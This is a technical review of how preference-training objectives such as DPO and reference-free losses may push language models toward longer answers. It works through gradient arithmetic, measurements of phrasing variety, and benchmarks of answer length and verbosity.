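DPO's cancellation relies on all wordings of an answer having the same reward. Suppose instead that two of the four wordings of each point add 0.07 to the reward and the other two subtract 0.07. Judges would choose the better wording of a point only 53.5% of the time. The average reward is still the same for short and long answers, but a long answer has more points whose wording can be improved, so the ideal DPO model would write long answers 86% of the time. Freedom of wording can therefore matter even with a reference model, provided that rewards add up over points. If judges averaged over points instead, the short answer would have a slight advantage.

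### What a finite set of pairs determines

Both formulas assume that judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the language model can represent any distribution, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the pairs cover every possible answer. Real data are far from meeting the last condition, because many preference datasets have only one pair per prompt, while even the ten-point answer in the example has a million wordings.

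Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that many different models can minimize the DPO loss. If a model minimizes it, so does any model that multiplies the probabilities of all the strings in the data by the same factor and spreads the remaining probability over other strings in any way. This is because the loss depends only on probability ratios between strings in the data. One pair per prompt fixes one ratio but leaves the overall shares of short and long answers undetermined.

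According to a theorem in Raheja and Pochhi's survey, DPO and other methods that train on a fixed set of pairs need data covering the answers of every possible model, while reinforcement learning on a model's own answers needs coverage only of what the best model would write. The ideal solutions are therefore a better guide to reinforcement learning than to training on fixed pairs. With fixed pairs, the outcome depends on where the model starts, how long it trains, and which other strings change when it trains on one.

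### Closing the gap between a short and a long string

In the running example, a particular long string starts with a log-probability of −14.6 and a particular short one with −3.5, a gap of 11.1 nats. The effect of this gap on training is visible in the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each log-probability changes. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen string's log-probability minus the rejected string's. Then for the summed reference-free loss,

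$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{RF}}}{\partial \log \pi(y_c)} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{RF}}}{\partial \log \pi(y_r)} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Training raises the chosen string's probability and lowers the rejected string's with equal weight $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. That weight is large when the chosen string scores below the rejected one and small when it is already ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 0.75 if the chosen string is the long one and at 0.25 if it is the short one. With $\beta = 1$, it starts at 0.99998 and 0.00002, so nearly all the training goes into making long strings more probable, even if long and short answers are chosen equally often.

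Meng and colleagues call this inflation of long sequences overcompensation and warn that it raises the risk of degenerate text. The route-planning work mentioned earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that a summed score favours short sequences.

Both conclusions are correct, but they apply to different uses of the score. A summed log-probability favours short strings when a program uses it to rank or search for answers, or as the reward itself. When a loss compares the score with human choices, the short string's higher initial score is an error to correct if people chose the long string, and leaves little to learn if they chose the short one. This is even clearer for SLiC-HF, a loss that Meng and colleagues list. It stops comparing two strings once the chosen one leads by a fixed margin, so if that margin is below 11.1 nats, the comparison has no effect when the short string is the chosen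 one.

The result also depends on how an update to one string affects others. Suppose judges are evenly split between a short string and a long one that begins with the same two points in the same words. The reference-free loss is then lowest when the two strings are equally probable. The table shows how often three simple models, which initially write long answers 50% of the time, would do so after small training steps had made the two strings equally probable.

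| What an update changes | Long answers after training |
|---|---|
| Only the string in the pair | 52% |
| The choices made in writing that string | 98% |
| All wordings of an answer equally | 99.998% |

The model in the middle row chooses whether to stop after the second point and, if it continues, which of four wordings to use for each later point. Every option at every choice has its own adjustable score. After training, the model continues past the second point 98% of the time, and along the trained string it picks the trained wording of each later point 60% of the time instead of 25%, so its answers become both longer and more formulaic.

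If each later point had only one wording, the short and long strings would have been equally probable from the start and training would have changed nothing. So without a reference model, paraphrases can lengthen answers even when judges have no preference about length. A language model shares its parameters across all strings, so it should behave more like the models in the lower two rows than the one in the top row.

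DPO would leave all three models at 50%. Kim and colleagues show that a DPO step raises a string's probability if the string wins more often than the current model implies, and lowers it if the string wins less often. When DPO starts, the implied win rate is 50% for every string, which matches an even split among judges. Under the reference-free loss with $\beta = 0.1$, the implied win rate of the long string is only 25%, so with an even split it wins more often than implied.

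DPO, by contrast, subtracts the gap that already exists under the reference model. Çağatan and Akgün plotted the batch average of this gap while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize, and found that it stayed within a fairly narrow range. They suggest that in such training the reference model may do little more than supply a margin, which a fixed number could replace. But large gaps can cancel out in a batch average, because the gap is usually negative when the chosen answer is longer and positive when the rejected answer is longer. A fixed margin cannot correct for both kinds of pair.

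Meng and colleagues got longer, lower-quality answers when they removed SimPO's length normalization. This result agrees with the calculation, but it doesn't show whether the number of paraphrases or the number of tokens was responsible.

### Token counts in the DPO gradient

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO also favours long answers, for a reason that does not involve paraphrases. The reward DPO assigns to an answer is a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. They argue that when the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, its extra tokens inflate the reward and contribute more to the updates, and that when it is shorter, DPO underestimates its reward and learns less from it.

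The point about the number of terms is correct, but an inflated reward does not strengthen an update. In Lu and colleagues' own equations, a single weight multiplies the whole update, and that weight shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. An overestimated reward therefore makes DPO's updates on a pair shrink sooner.

Whether a longer chosen answer gets an inflated reward depends on how the probabilities change during training. Suppose one answer has 300 tokens and the other has 100. If each chosen token gains 0.02 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model and each rejected token loses 0.02, the chosen answer leads by 8 nats whichever answer is longer. If both answers become more probable, with gains of 0.03 per chosen token and 0.02 per rejected token, the chosen answer's lead is 7 nats when it is longer and −3 when it is shorter.

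If both answers become less probable, with losses of 0.02 per chosen token and 0.03 per rejected token, the numbers swap. The pair with the longer chosen answer then has a lead of −3 and a weight of 0.57, against 0.33 for the pair with the shorter chosen answer. DPO would give more weight to long chosen answers because it underestimates their rewards. This may be the more relevant case, since the probabilities of both answers often fall in real DPO training.

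In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that each derivative is inversely proportional to that answer's probability. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so they conclude that DPO is far more sensitive to the longer answer in a pair.

The ratio is correct, but it does not affect training. In the running example, the derivative with respect to probability is 65,536 times larger for the long string than for the short one. But the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the same parameter change typically moves the long string's probability by a correspondingly smaller amount, and the two factors cancel. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are exactly equal in size, as they are for the reference-free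 loss. Raheja and Pochhi's survey states the inequality for log-probabilities, where it does not hold.

The remaining factor is the number of terms, but tokens do not all count equally. The gradient on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a token predicted with 99.9% confidence gets only about a thousandth of the gradient that a very unlikely token gets. A memorized multiplication table would contribute almost nothing despite its many tokens.

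That complicates the earlier comparison between recited text and free prose, since both token counts and paraphrase counts predict a weak effect for text the model already knows. A better comparison would use text that is new to the model but has only one correct form, such as a list of serial numbers, because it would have many uncertain tokens and no paraphrases.

### Rejecting one wording out of a million

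Liu and colleagues also note that making a long rejected answer less probable does not necessarily make the short chosen answer the preferred one. Counting paraphrases can strengthen this argument. Rejecting one of the 16 short strings can remove a sixteenth of the short class's probability, while rejecting one of the million long strings removes almost none of the long class's. If long and short answers are rejected equally often, the short class should therefore lose more probability.

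This argument considers only half of each pair, though it looks like the strongest case for a paraphrase effect under DPO. The next table shows results for the same three simple models, each trained with DPO on one pair until the chosen string leads by 10 nats, a reward lead of 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. The entries show how often each model then writes long answers, again starting from 50%.

| What an update changes | Long string chosen | Long string rejected | Average |
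|---|---|---|---|
| Only the string in the pair | 52% | 9% | 30% |
| The choices made in writing that string | 97% | 11% | 54% |
| All wordings of an answer equally | 99.995% | 0.005% | 50% |

In the top row, paraphrases make answers shorter on average. Rejecting a single long string has almost no effect, as expected from the argument, but choosing one also has almost no effect. The chosen long string becomes 150 times as probable and still accounts for less than 0.01% of answers, while a chosen short string rises from 3% to 83%.

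The middle row shows a lengthening effect. When the long string is rejected, 7.9 of the required 10 nats come from making its particular wording less probable, and only 2.1 come from making continuation past the second point less probable. When the long string is chosen, its wording can become only so probable, so 3.5 nats have to come from making continuation more probable. DPO therefore learns to continue somewhat more readily than it learns to stop. The average share of long answers rises from 50% to 54%, far less than the rise to 98% without a reference model.

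In the bottom row, choosing and rejecting have equal and opposite effects, and the number of paraphrases makes no difference. Whether the argument holds therefore depends on how updates spread from one wording to others. These calculations use very simple models, and no published experiment seems to have tested the argument directly. A test would need to measure how often a model gives a particular answer, however it is worded, because the probability of the rejected string alone would reveal little.

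### How far an update spreads

Kim and colleagues' theory includes the premise behind the top row, that a DPO step does not change the probability of a string absent from the data. Their experiment shows that real models don't behave this way. After one training step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more probable, the rejected answer became less probable, and the probabilities of unrelated answers hardly changed. But an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more probable, although it wasn't in the data.

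*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) tracked 500 training examples, along with variants similar to the preferred and rejected programs. During DPO on preferences about whether code was correct, the model's confidence in all of these answers fell, and it fell most for the rejected programs and their variants. Rejecting one version of a program evidently lowers the model's confidence in similar versions too, though the same may not hold for prose.

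Most of the paraphrase advantage would disappear even if the effect of a rejection spread only partly to other wordings of the same answer. Suppose rejecting a string lowers its log-probability by 5 nats and lowers every other wording's by 1 nat, while the other answer class is unaffected. One rejection in the long class would reduce that class from 50% to 27% of answers, and one in the short class would instead reduce the short class from 50% to 26%. With no spread, the long class would stay at 50% and the short class would fall to 48%. The difference between the classes is small after one rejection in both cases, and it would build up over many rejections only if there were little or no spread.

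Spreading can also reach much further than paraphrases. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of prompts, both the preferred and the dispreferred answer were refusals. The training instead lowered the share of training prompts that the models refused, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

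This shows that training on two strings can shift probability away from a whole class of answers, including the class that contains the chosen answer. Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs containing no refusals, so the effect isn't simply due to rejected refusals making other refusals less likely.

### When both answers become less probable

The probability of chosen answers can fall during preference training, which Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on how much the chosen answer gains relative to the rejected one. If the chosen string's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the rejected string's falls by 12, the loss improves as much as if the chosen string's had risen by 10 and the rejected string's had not changed. The lost probability goes to strings outside the pair, which can be long or short.

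Displacement can occur even with one-token answers. Razin and colleagues also trained models on a single prompt with such answers, and the chosen token's probability fell by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains part of this with the "squeezing effect". Lowering the probability of an unlikely token moves most of the freed probability to the token that was already most likely, and other tokens can also lose probability. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. After one large step, they have about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%, so the second and third tokens lose probability even though nothing in the data counted against them.

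*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes squeezing to the updates from rejected answers. It finds that these updates make errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

The squeezing effect could make answers longer or shorter. If the end token is the most likely next token after the model finishes a point, squeezing makes the model stop there more often. In the middle of a sentence, the end token is already unlikely, and squeezing makes it even less likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect may explain why some models keep repeating phrases after preference training, which would lengthen answers.

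Squeezing depends on the probabilities of individual tokens, so the low total probability of a long string does not cause it by itself. Ren and Sutherland expect squeezing to be worst when other models or people wrote the rejected answers, since these contain more tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. Longer answers of this kind provide more opportunities for squeezing, but they would do so even if they had only one correct wording.

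Razin and colleagues found a more direct connection between displacement and length. Before predicting each token, a model computes an internal vector called a hidden embedding. Their measure of similarity between two answers, the CHES score, adds up these vectors over each answer:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{c}_k,\; \sum_j h^{r}_j \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{c}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here $h^c_k$ and $h^r_j$ are the hidden embeddings for the chosen and rejected answers, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions. Their theory predicts that the chosen answer loses more probability when the score is higher.

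To test this, they sorted pairs by score into groups of 512 and trained models on them with DPO. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. In the examples they inspected, high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, while low-scoring pairs tended to have a longer chosen one.

The formula explains the pattern because longer answers contribute more positive terms. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. If every inner product were 1, a pair with a 100-token chosen answer and a 300-token rejected answer would score 20,000, and swapping the lengths would give −60,000. DPO should therefore tend to raise the probability of long chosen answers and lower the probability of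 short ones paired with long rejected answers.

This is better evidence of a length asymmetry in DPO than the arguments about inflated rewards or derivatives. But Razin and colleagues measured the probabilities of the training answers, not the length of the models' outputs after training, and a short chosen answer can lose probability while other short answers gain it. The score also has one vector per token and no term for the number of other wordings, so the asymmetry it describes comes from token counts and would exist even if every answer had only one wording.

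## Measurements of phrasing variety and answer length in trained models

The hypothesis assumes that a trained model has many ways to word an answer, and that the number multiplies as the answer gets longer. The worked example assigned four wordings to each point. For real models, the closest thing to a direct measurement is the branching factor, which *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) defines as the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step.

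### The branching factor

A model that always chose evenly between two next tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Real models are uneven, with one obvious continuation at some steps and hundreds of plausible ones at others, so the branching factor $B$ is a kind of average:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y)}{N}\right)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy, in nats, of the model's complete answers to a prompt, and $N$ is their length in tokens. The logarithm of $B$ is therefore the amount of free choice per token, written as $h$ in the discussion of SFT.

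Nobody can list every possible answer, so Yang and colleagues estimate the entropy from 50 sampled answers per prompt. They sample at temperature 1 and, at each step, keep only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. For short answers, they compute the entropy at every step and average it over the tokens. For long answers, they average the negative log-probabilities of the tokens the model picked, which takes much less computation. They prove that the two averages converge as answers get longer.

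They compared base models with aligned models, meaning models that developers have fine-tuned on instructions or preferences. The tasks included exam questions, news articles and stories. The base models' branching factors were usually two to five times those of the aligned models. At the start of an answer the difference could be tenfold, with about 12 plausible next tokens for a base model and 1.2 for its aligned version. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) found that average entropy per token also fell, from 1.48 in a base model to 0.96 in an aligned one.

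Yang and colleagues also measured the branching factor on a story-writing task for a publicly released series of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training). SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35. Either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, then lowered it to 2.17. The table converts these values into the effective number of different answers, $B^N$, at two lengths. The last row shows the result if the factor of 1.2 applied throughout an answer.

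| Stage | Branching factor | Nats per token | 100-token answers | 300-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 4.05 | 1.40 | 10⁶¹ | 10¹⁸² |
| After SFT | 2.35 | 0.85 | 10³⁷ | 10¹¹¹ |
| After DPO or PPO | 2.17 | 0.77 | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁰¹ |
| Strongly aligned | 1.2 | 0.18 | 8 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10²³ |

Alignment greatly reduces the variety of phrasing, but even the last row leaves far more than the worked example, whose ten-point answer had about a million wordings.

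The post-SFT row matters most for a contrastive objective because preference training usually starts from that model. At 0.85 nats per token, a typical 300-token answer starts about 171 nats below a typical 100-token answer, compared with 11.1 nats in the worked example. DPO subtracts this gap, but under the summed reference-free loss with $\beta = 0.1$, a pair would start with a weight of almost exactly 1 if the longer answer is chosen and about 4 × 10⁻⁸ if it is rejected.

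Whether SFT or DPO removes more variety differs between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%, but in the 13-billion-parameter version SFT cut it by 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%. Yang and colleagues warn that 50 samples miss rare continuations, so their values are probably too low, and that values for models with different tokenizers are not comparable.

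### What happens as an answer gets longer

The table assumes a constant branching factor, but Yang and colleagues found that it often falls as an answer proceeds. To find out why, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's answer with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model wrote more. Both base and aligned models showed this pattern, so they attribute the decline to the model conditioning on its own growing text. Alignment lowers the branching factor throughout the answer and makes its early fall steeper.

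The number of possible answers grows more slowly if each additional token multiplies it by a smaller factor. Suppose the factor is 2 for each of the first 100 tokens and 1.2 for each token after that. There are then about 10³⁰ answers of 100 tokens and 10⁴⁶ of 300 tokens. Extrapolating from the first 100 tokens would give about 10⁹⁰ answers of 300 tokens, which is too high by 44 orders of magnitude.

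The growth is still exponential in the long run if the factor settles above 1. At a factor of 1.1, every additional 100 tokens multiplies the number of answers by almost 14,000. Growth would stop being exponential only if the free choice per token kept shrinking towards zero. If the $t$-th token carried $10/t$ nats of free choice, for example, doubling the length would multiply the number of answers by about a thousand, whether the answer grew from 100 tokens to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The measured values don't seem to follow this pattern. Even for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had very little variety, the factor stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4.

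The trend is roughly exponential, but the rate varies within an answer. If paraphrases create a pressure towards length, each extra token should add less to that pressure late in an answer than early on, so a wordy introduction would contribute more than an equally long closing summary.

The branching factor also complicates comparisons between short and long answers because it gives every sampled answer equal weight regardless of length, as Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. Suppose half of a model's answers have 50 tokens at 1 nat per token, and half have 250 tokens at 0.2 nats per token. Every answer then carries 50 nats. But the average rate is 0.6 nats per token and the average length is 150 tokens. Multiplying these averages gives 90 nats, which overstates the number of answers by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

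Their alternative, Canopy Entropy, adds up the entropy at every step until the answer ends, including the uncertainty about whether to stop. They prove that the total equals the joint entropy of an answer's length and content, so its exponential is the effective number of complete answers. For each prompt, they also calculate the correlation between the length of a model's answers and their entropy per token. This correlation was often negative in base models, as in the example. Fine-tuning mostly shifted it in the positive direction, across sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories.

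That result slightly supports the hypothesis's premise, because it means that fine-tuned models' long answers are not especially repetitive or predictable. It is also compatible with a falling branching factor, which can decline within each answer and still have a higher average across a 300-token answer than across a 100-token answer to the same question.

### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

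The branching factor counts strings, so two stories with different plots are as different by this measure as two versions of the same story. The numbers in the table therefore can't yet be read as counts of paraphrases, especially since most of them come from story-writing, which leaves much open besides the wording.

Kuhn and colleagues designed semantic entropy to measure how much answers vary in meaning, ignoring differences in phrasing. They sample several answers to a question and group those that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over groups instead of strings. If ten samples give the same fact in ten different wordings, the semantic entropy is zero.

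Since every string belongs to one answer class, the total entropy of a model's answers splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(Y) = H(A) + H(Y \mid A)$$

Here $H(A)$ is the semantic entropy and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. The exponential of $H(Y \mid A)$ is the effective number of paraphrases, which is the quantity needed to test the hypothesis. If a model's answers have 6 nats of entropy and 2 come from meaning, the other 4 come from wording, which is equivalent to about 55 paraphrases.

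This subtraction works for short factual answers but fails for long ones. Two 300-token answers rarely imply each other, because each usually includes details the other lacks. Almost every sample therefore forms its own group. Ten samples in ten groups of equal weight give a semantic entropy of 2.3 nats. Subtracting that from the 77 nats of a 100-token story would attribute nearly all the variety to wording, even if the ten stories had nothing in common.

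Later versions of semantic entropy address parts of the problem. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a discrete version that counts the samples in each group instead of adding up their probabilities. It also discusses Kernel Language Entropy and Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy, which replace strict grouping with degrees of similarity. Researchers have mainly used these measures to detect wrong answers, and nobody seems to have combined them with a branching factor to count the paraphrases of long answers.

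Exam questions partly avoid this difficulty, because worked solutions to the same question tend to go through similar steps. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.28 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science and mathematics questions, at a lower sampling temperature of 0.6. At that rate, a 100-token solution would have about 5 × 10¹⁰ versions. Some of those differ in their reasoning, so the number of paraphrases is smaller, but it would be only a handful if the reasoning varied enormously. The base model's factor was only slightly higher, at 1.31, so alignment removes much less variety from these solutions than from stories.

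Evidence is mixed on which kind of variety fine-tuning removes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports a clear loss of variety in meaning. Given open prompts such as "Think of a food" 50 times each, the fine-tuned model concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model in every domain. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models vary their vocabulary more than base models, but vary their meanings less and their sentence structures less still.

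*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) compared several training objectives on one model, which was trained to summarize Reddit posts and tested on news articles. After SFT alone, the model scored 0.86 for variety of sentence structure and 0.46 for variety of meaning. DPO reduced these scores to 0.75 and 0.24, and PPO reduced them to 0.63 and 0.21. When the SFT examples were only news articles, every method scored almost the same. When they included both Reddit posts and news articles, DPO still lowered variety of sentence structure from 0.87 to 0.72 and variety of meaning from 0.31 to 0.21.

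*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted only valid outputs and reached the opposite conclusion about meaning. Fine-tuned models produced a greater variety of meanings than base models because more of their outputs were valid. Preference training made the wording of programs more uniform but the wording of creative writing more varied.

The branching factor can fall because a model produces fewer paraphrases, fewer ideas or less nonsense, but only the loss of paraphrases reduces paraphrase multiplicity. Cheng and colleagues found that, after controlling for length, variety of meaning tracks entropy per token nearly three times as strongly in fine-tuned models as in base models. This suggests that fine-tuning does reduce variety of wording, and more of the remaining choices may be about what to say.

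### How long the answers of released models run

Most data on answer length can't distinguish useful detail from padding. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid this problem by asking only for things that need a very short answer. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts in English:

- 60 are empty of content or too vague to act on, such as a row of emoticons or the word "help". A brief request for clarification is enough.
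- 126 ask for a single fact, such as who wrote *1984*.
- 118 ask for one line of code or a single command.

For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that they judged correct, clear and sufficient. A model's excess length is the number of characters it writes beyond that, or zero if it writes fewer. For example, if the shortest answer to a question about the freezing point of water is "0" and the model writes 147 characters about pressure and impurities, the excess is 146. The overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of the median excesses for the three kinds of prompt. It excludes formatting marks and any reasoning before the visible answer.

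The 76 entries on the leaderboard range from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Some entries are the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The models date from 2023 to the end of 2025. Newer ones tend to be wordier, but the correlation with release date is only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates. If there were no trend, a correlation at least that strong would arise about 12% of the time.

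Individual model families don't follow a steady trend either. The figure for OpenAI's models rose from 51 for GPT-4 to 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, then fell to 101 for GPT-5 and 87 for GPT-5.2. The GLM series fell from 1,427 to 931 to 66 over three successive versions. Developers can evidently overcome whatever pushes models towards long answers.

The same model's results also differ greatly across the three kinds of prompt. GPT-5 had a median excess of 273 characters on vague prompts but only 9 on factual questions, while Grok 4.1 Fast had 27 on vague prompts and 263 on factual ones. A general pressure towards long strings should lengthen all three kinds of answer, since an unneeded explanation can take many forms after any of them. These contrasts look more like habits learned for particular situations. A general pressure could contribute as well, but YapBench can't detect it because it compares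 finished products whose training differed in many ways.

### Wordiness and uncertainty

Models may also write more when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to human hesitation. They gave 14 models questions from five datasets, keeping only questions whose reference answers had at most three words, and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose.

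In the study's detailed results, GPT-4o was verbose 29.4% of the time on average across five datasets, and Llama 3 70B had the lowest average, at 13.6%. The study's best-known figure, 50.4% for GPT-4, is GPT-4o's rate on a single dataset of questions about books and film scripts. The threshold is very strict ("Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" counts as verbose), so these percentages mainly measure how often a model adds a few words against instructions.

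Verbose responses were less accurate, containing on average 12 percentage points fewer of the reference answer's words than concise ones, even though a longer response has more chances to include them. A later version, *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2025), used GPT-3.5 Turbo to decide which responses were verbose, and the average gap shrank to 8.6 points. The frequencies of verbosity are the same in both versions, so they probably still come from the three-token rule.

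The researchers also found that uncertainty rose with response length in all four models they tested for it. They suggest that this starts with the first token. When a model is confident about a numerical answer, it gives high probability to the first digit and can stop once the number is complete. When it is uncertain, no informative token has a high probability, so it often picks a safe opening such as "Average" and has to keep writing because a response can't end there. It may also list several possibilities to raise the chance of including the right one, as when a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" to a question about bunny costumes.

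This mechanism does not depend on the number of paraphrases or on preference training. But uncertainty in the three open models was measured by perplexity, which is high when individual tokens are hard to predict. A model that puts most of its probability on the correct answer, spread across many phrasings, can have the same perplexity as one that spreads its probability across different answers. Semantic entropy would distinguish the two cases. The lower accuracy of verbose responses suggests that uncertainty about the answer itself was at least part of the cause.

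However, uncertainty can't explain most of what YapBench measures. Nearly every current model can correctly name who discovered penicillin, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 answered that question with several paragraphs on the drug's history. Uncertainty may explain why a model writes more on one question than another, but the paraphrase hypothesis is about why training makes its answers longer in general.

### Longer answers with less variety

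In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the length and variety of answers from the base version of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat. They sampled five answers to each question in two sets of open-ended questions. They measured similarity as the average share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common.

| Model | Length, controversial questions | Similarity | Length, general questions | Similarity |
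|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 37 | 0.17 | 149 | 0.11 |
| Llama 2 with three examples in the prompt | 203 | 0.23 | 261 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 552 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 | 355 | 0.36 |

Llama 2 Chat's answers are several times as long as the base model's and much more similar to each other. The extra length could explain part of the increase in similarity, since long texts share more common words. But GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most similar answers to the controversial questions and wrote less than a quarter as much as Llama 2 Chat, so a model's answers can be similar without being long.

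A model with so little variety can still be under pressure from the number of paraphrases, because training can reduce the variety that drives this pressure. In the earlier toy model that adjusts each choice along a trained string, reference-free training made answers longer while reducing the effective number of wordings of each later point on that string from 4 to about 3.

SFT on long, uniformly written examples would produce the same combination without that mechanism, because the number of paraphrases cancels in SFT. A low branching factor in a finished model is therefore compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires comparing models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data with different objectives.

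Lake and colleagues argue that the long answers combine what the base model spreads over several short ones. When asked a yes-or-no question on a disputed topic, the base model usually took one side, while Llama 2 Chat more often presented both. GPT-4, acting as judge, usually rated the base model's answers as unhelpful when they included something that Llama 2 Chat left out. If this explanation is right, much of the added length is content rather than verbosity, and some of the variety that appeared across the base model's answers now appears within each answer.

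The second row of the table is the hardest to explain by training objectives. Lake and colleagues put three questions with well-written answers before each new question and left the base model's parameters unchanged. This closed 44% of the length gap between Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on the controversial questions and 28% on the general ones. A few example answers can therefore produce a substantial part of the increase in length without further training.

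## Experiments that separate the objective from the data

Several research groups have trained copies of one model on the same preference pairs with different losses, or on different pairs with the same loss, usually to test a new loss rather than to explain verbosity. Their results show that the loss affects response length even when the pairs stay the same. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of paraphrases, because every change of loss also changed something else.

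### Removing length normalization

Meng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with SimPO but removed its length normalization, which leaves the summed reference-free loss plus a target margin. Mistral-Base had been through SFT only, and its preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where the chosen answer tends to be longer. Mistral-Instruct was already a finished chat model. Its pairs were its own answers, ranked by a reward model, and the chosen and rejected answers were about equally long.

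Both models got much worse without normalization. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general questions, the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral-Instruct. The effect on length was less consistent. The table gives average lengths, in characters for AlpacaEval and in tokens for Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

| Benchmark and model | With normalization | Without | Change |
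|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, Mistral-Base | 1,868 | 2,345 | +26% |
| AlpacaEval, Mistral-Instruct | 2,193 | 2,067 | −6% |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Base | 699 | 851 | +22% |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral-Instruct | 539 | 679 | +26% |

Meng and colleagues write that normalization shortened answers by up to 25% in most cases. Their figures show reductions of 18% to 21% in three of the four cases, and 25% is closer to the increase in length when normalization is removed. In the fourth, answers were slightly longer with normalization.

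The Mistral-Instruct results matter most for the hypothesis, which predicts that a summed reference-free loss lengthens answers even when the pairs are balanced for length. Answers got longer on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval.

Some of the added length also came from repetition rather than ordinary verbosity. Meng and colleagues found that the models trained without normalization produced long, repetitive patterns. Repetition adds tokens but few choices of wording, because a looping model predicts each next token with near certainty. The averages don't show how much of the increase came from loops and how much from wordy but coherent prose.

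This experiment also doesn't separate the effect of paraphrases from the effect of token counts. Averaging removes most of a long answer's initial disadvantage in score, a disadvantage that partly reflects the many ways the answer could have been worded. But averaging also divides the gradient by the answer's length, which removes the extra weight of long answers. The scale changes too, because a sum over 300 tokens is 300 times as large as the average. Unless $\beta$ falls by a similar factor, training on the sum pushes hard on pairs that are in the wrong order and almost ignores the rest, which may have caused some of the damage to quality.

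### Probability and generated length

Meng and colleagues also tested whether each trained model assigned higher probability per token to longer answers, using answers it had not trained on. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability per token was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. SimPO's figure was close to that of the model before preference training.

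A correlation of 0.82 means that longer answers almost always had a higher average log-probability per token. We would expect this if training had to raise the total log-probabilities of long chosen answers above those of short rejected ones. Another measurement fits the same explanation. When the chosen answer was the shorter one, the model trained without normalization gave the rejected answer the higher average log-probability. The summed loss has little left to correct in such pairs. SimPO gave the chosen answer the higher average regardless of the difference in length.

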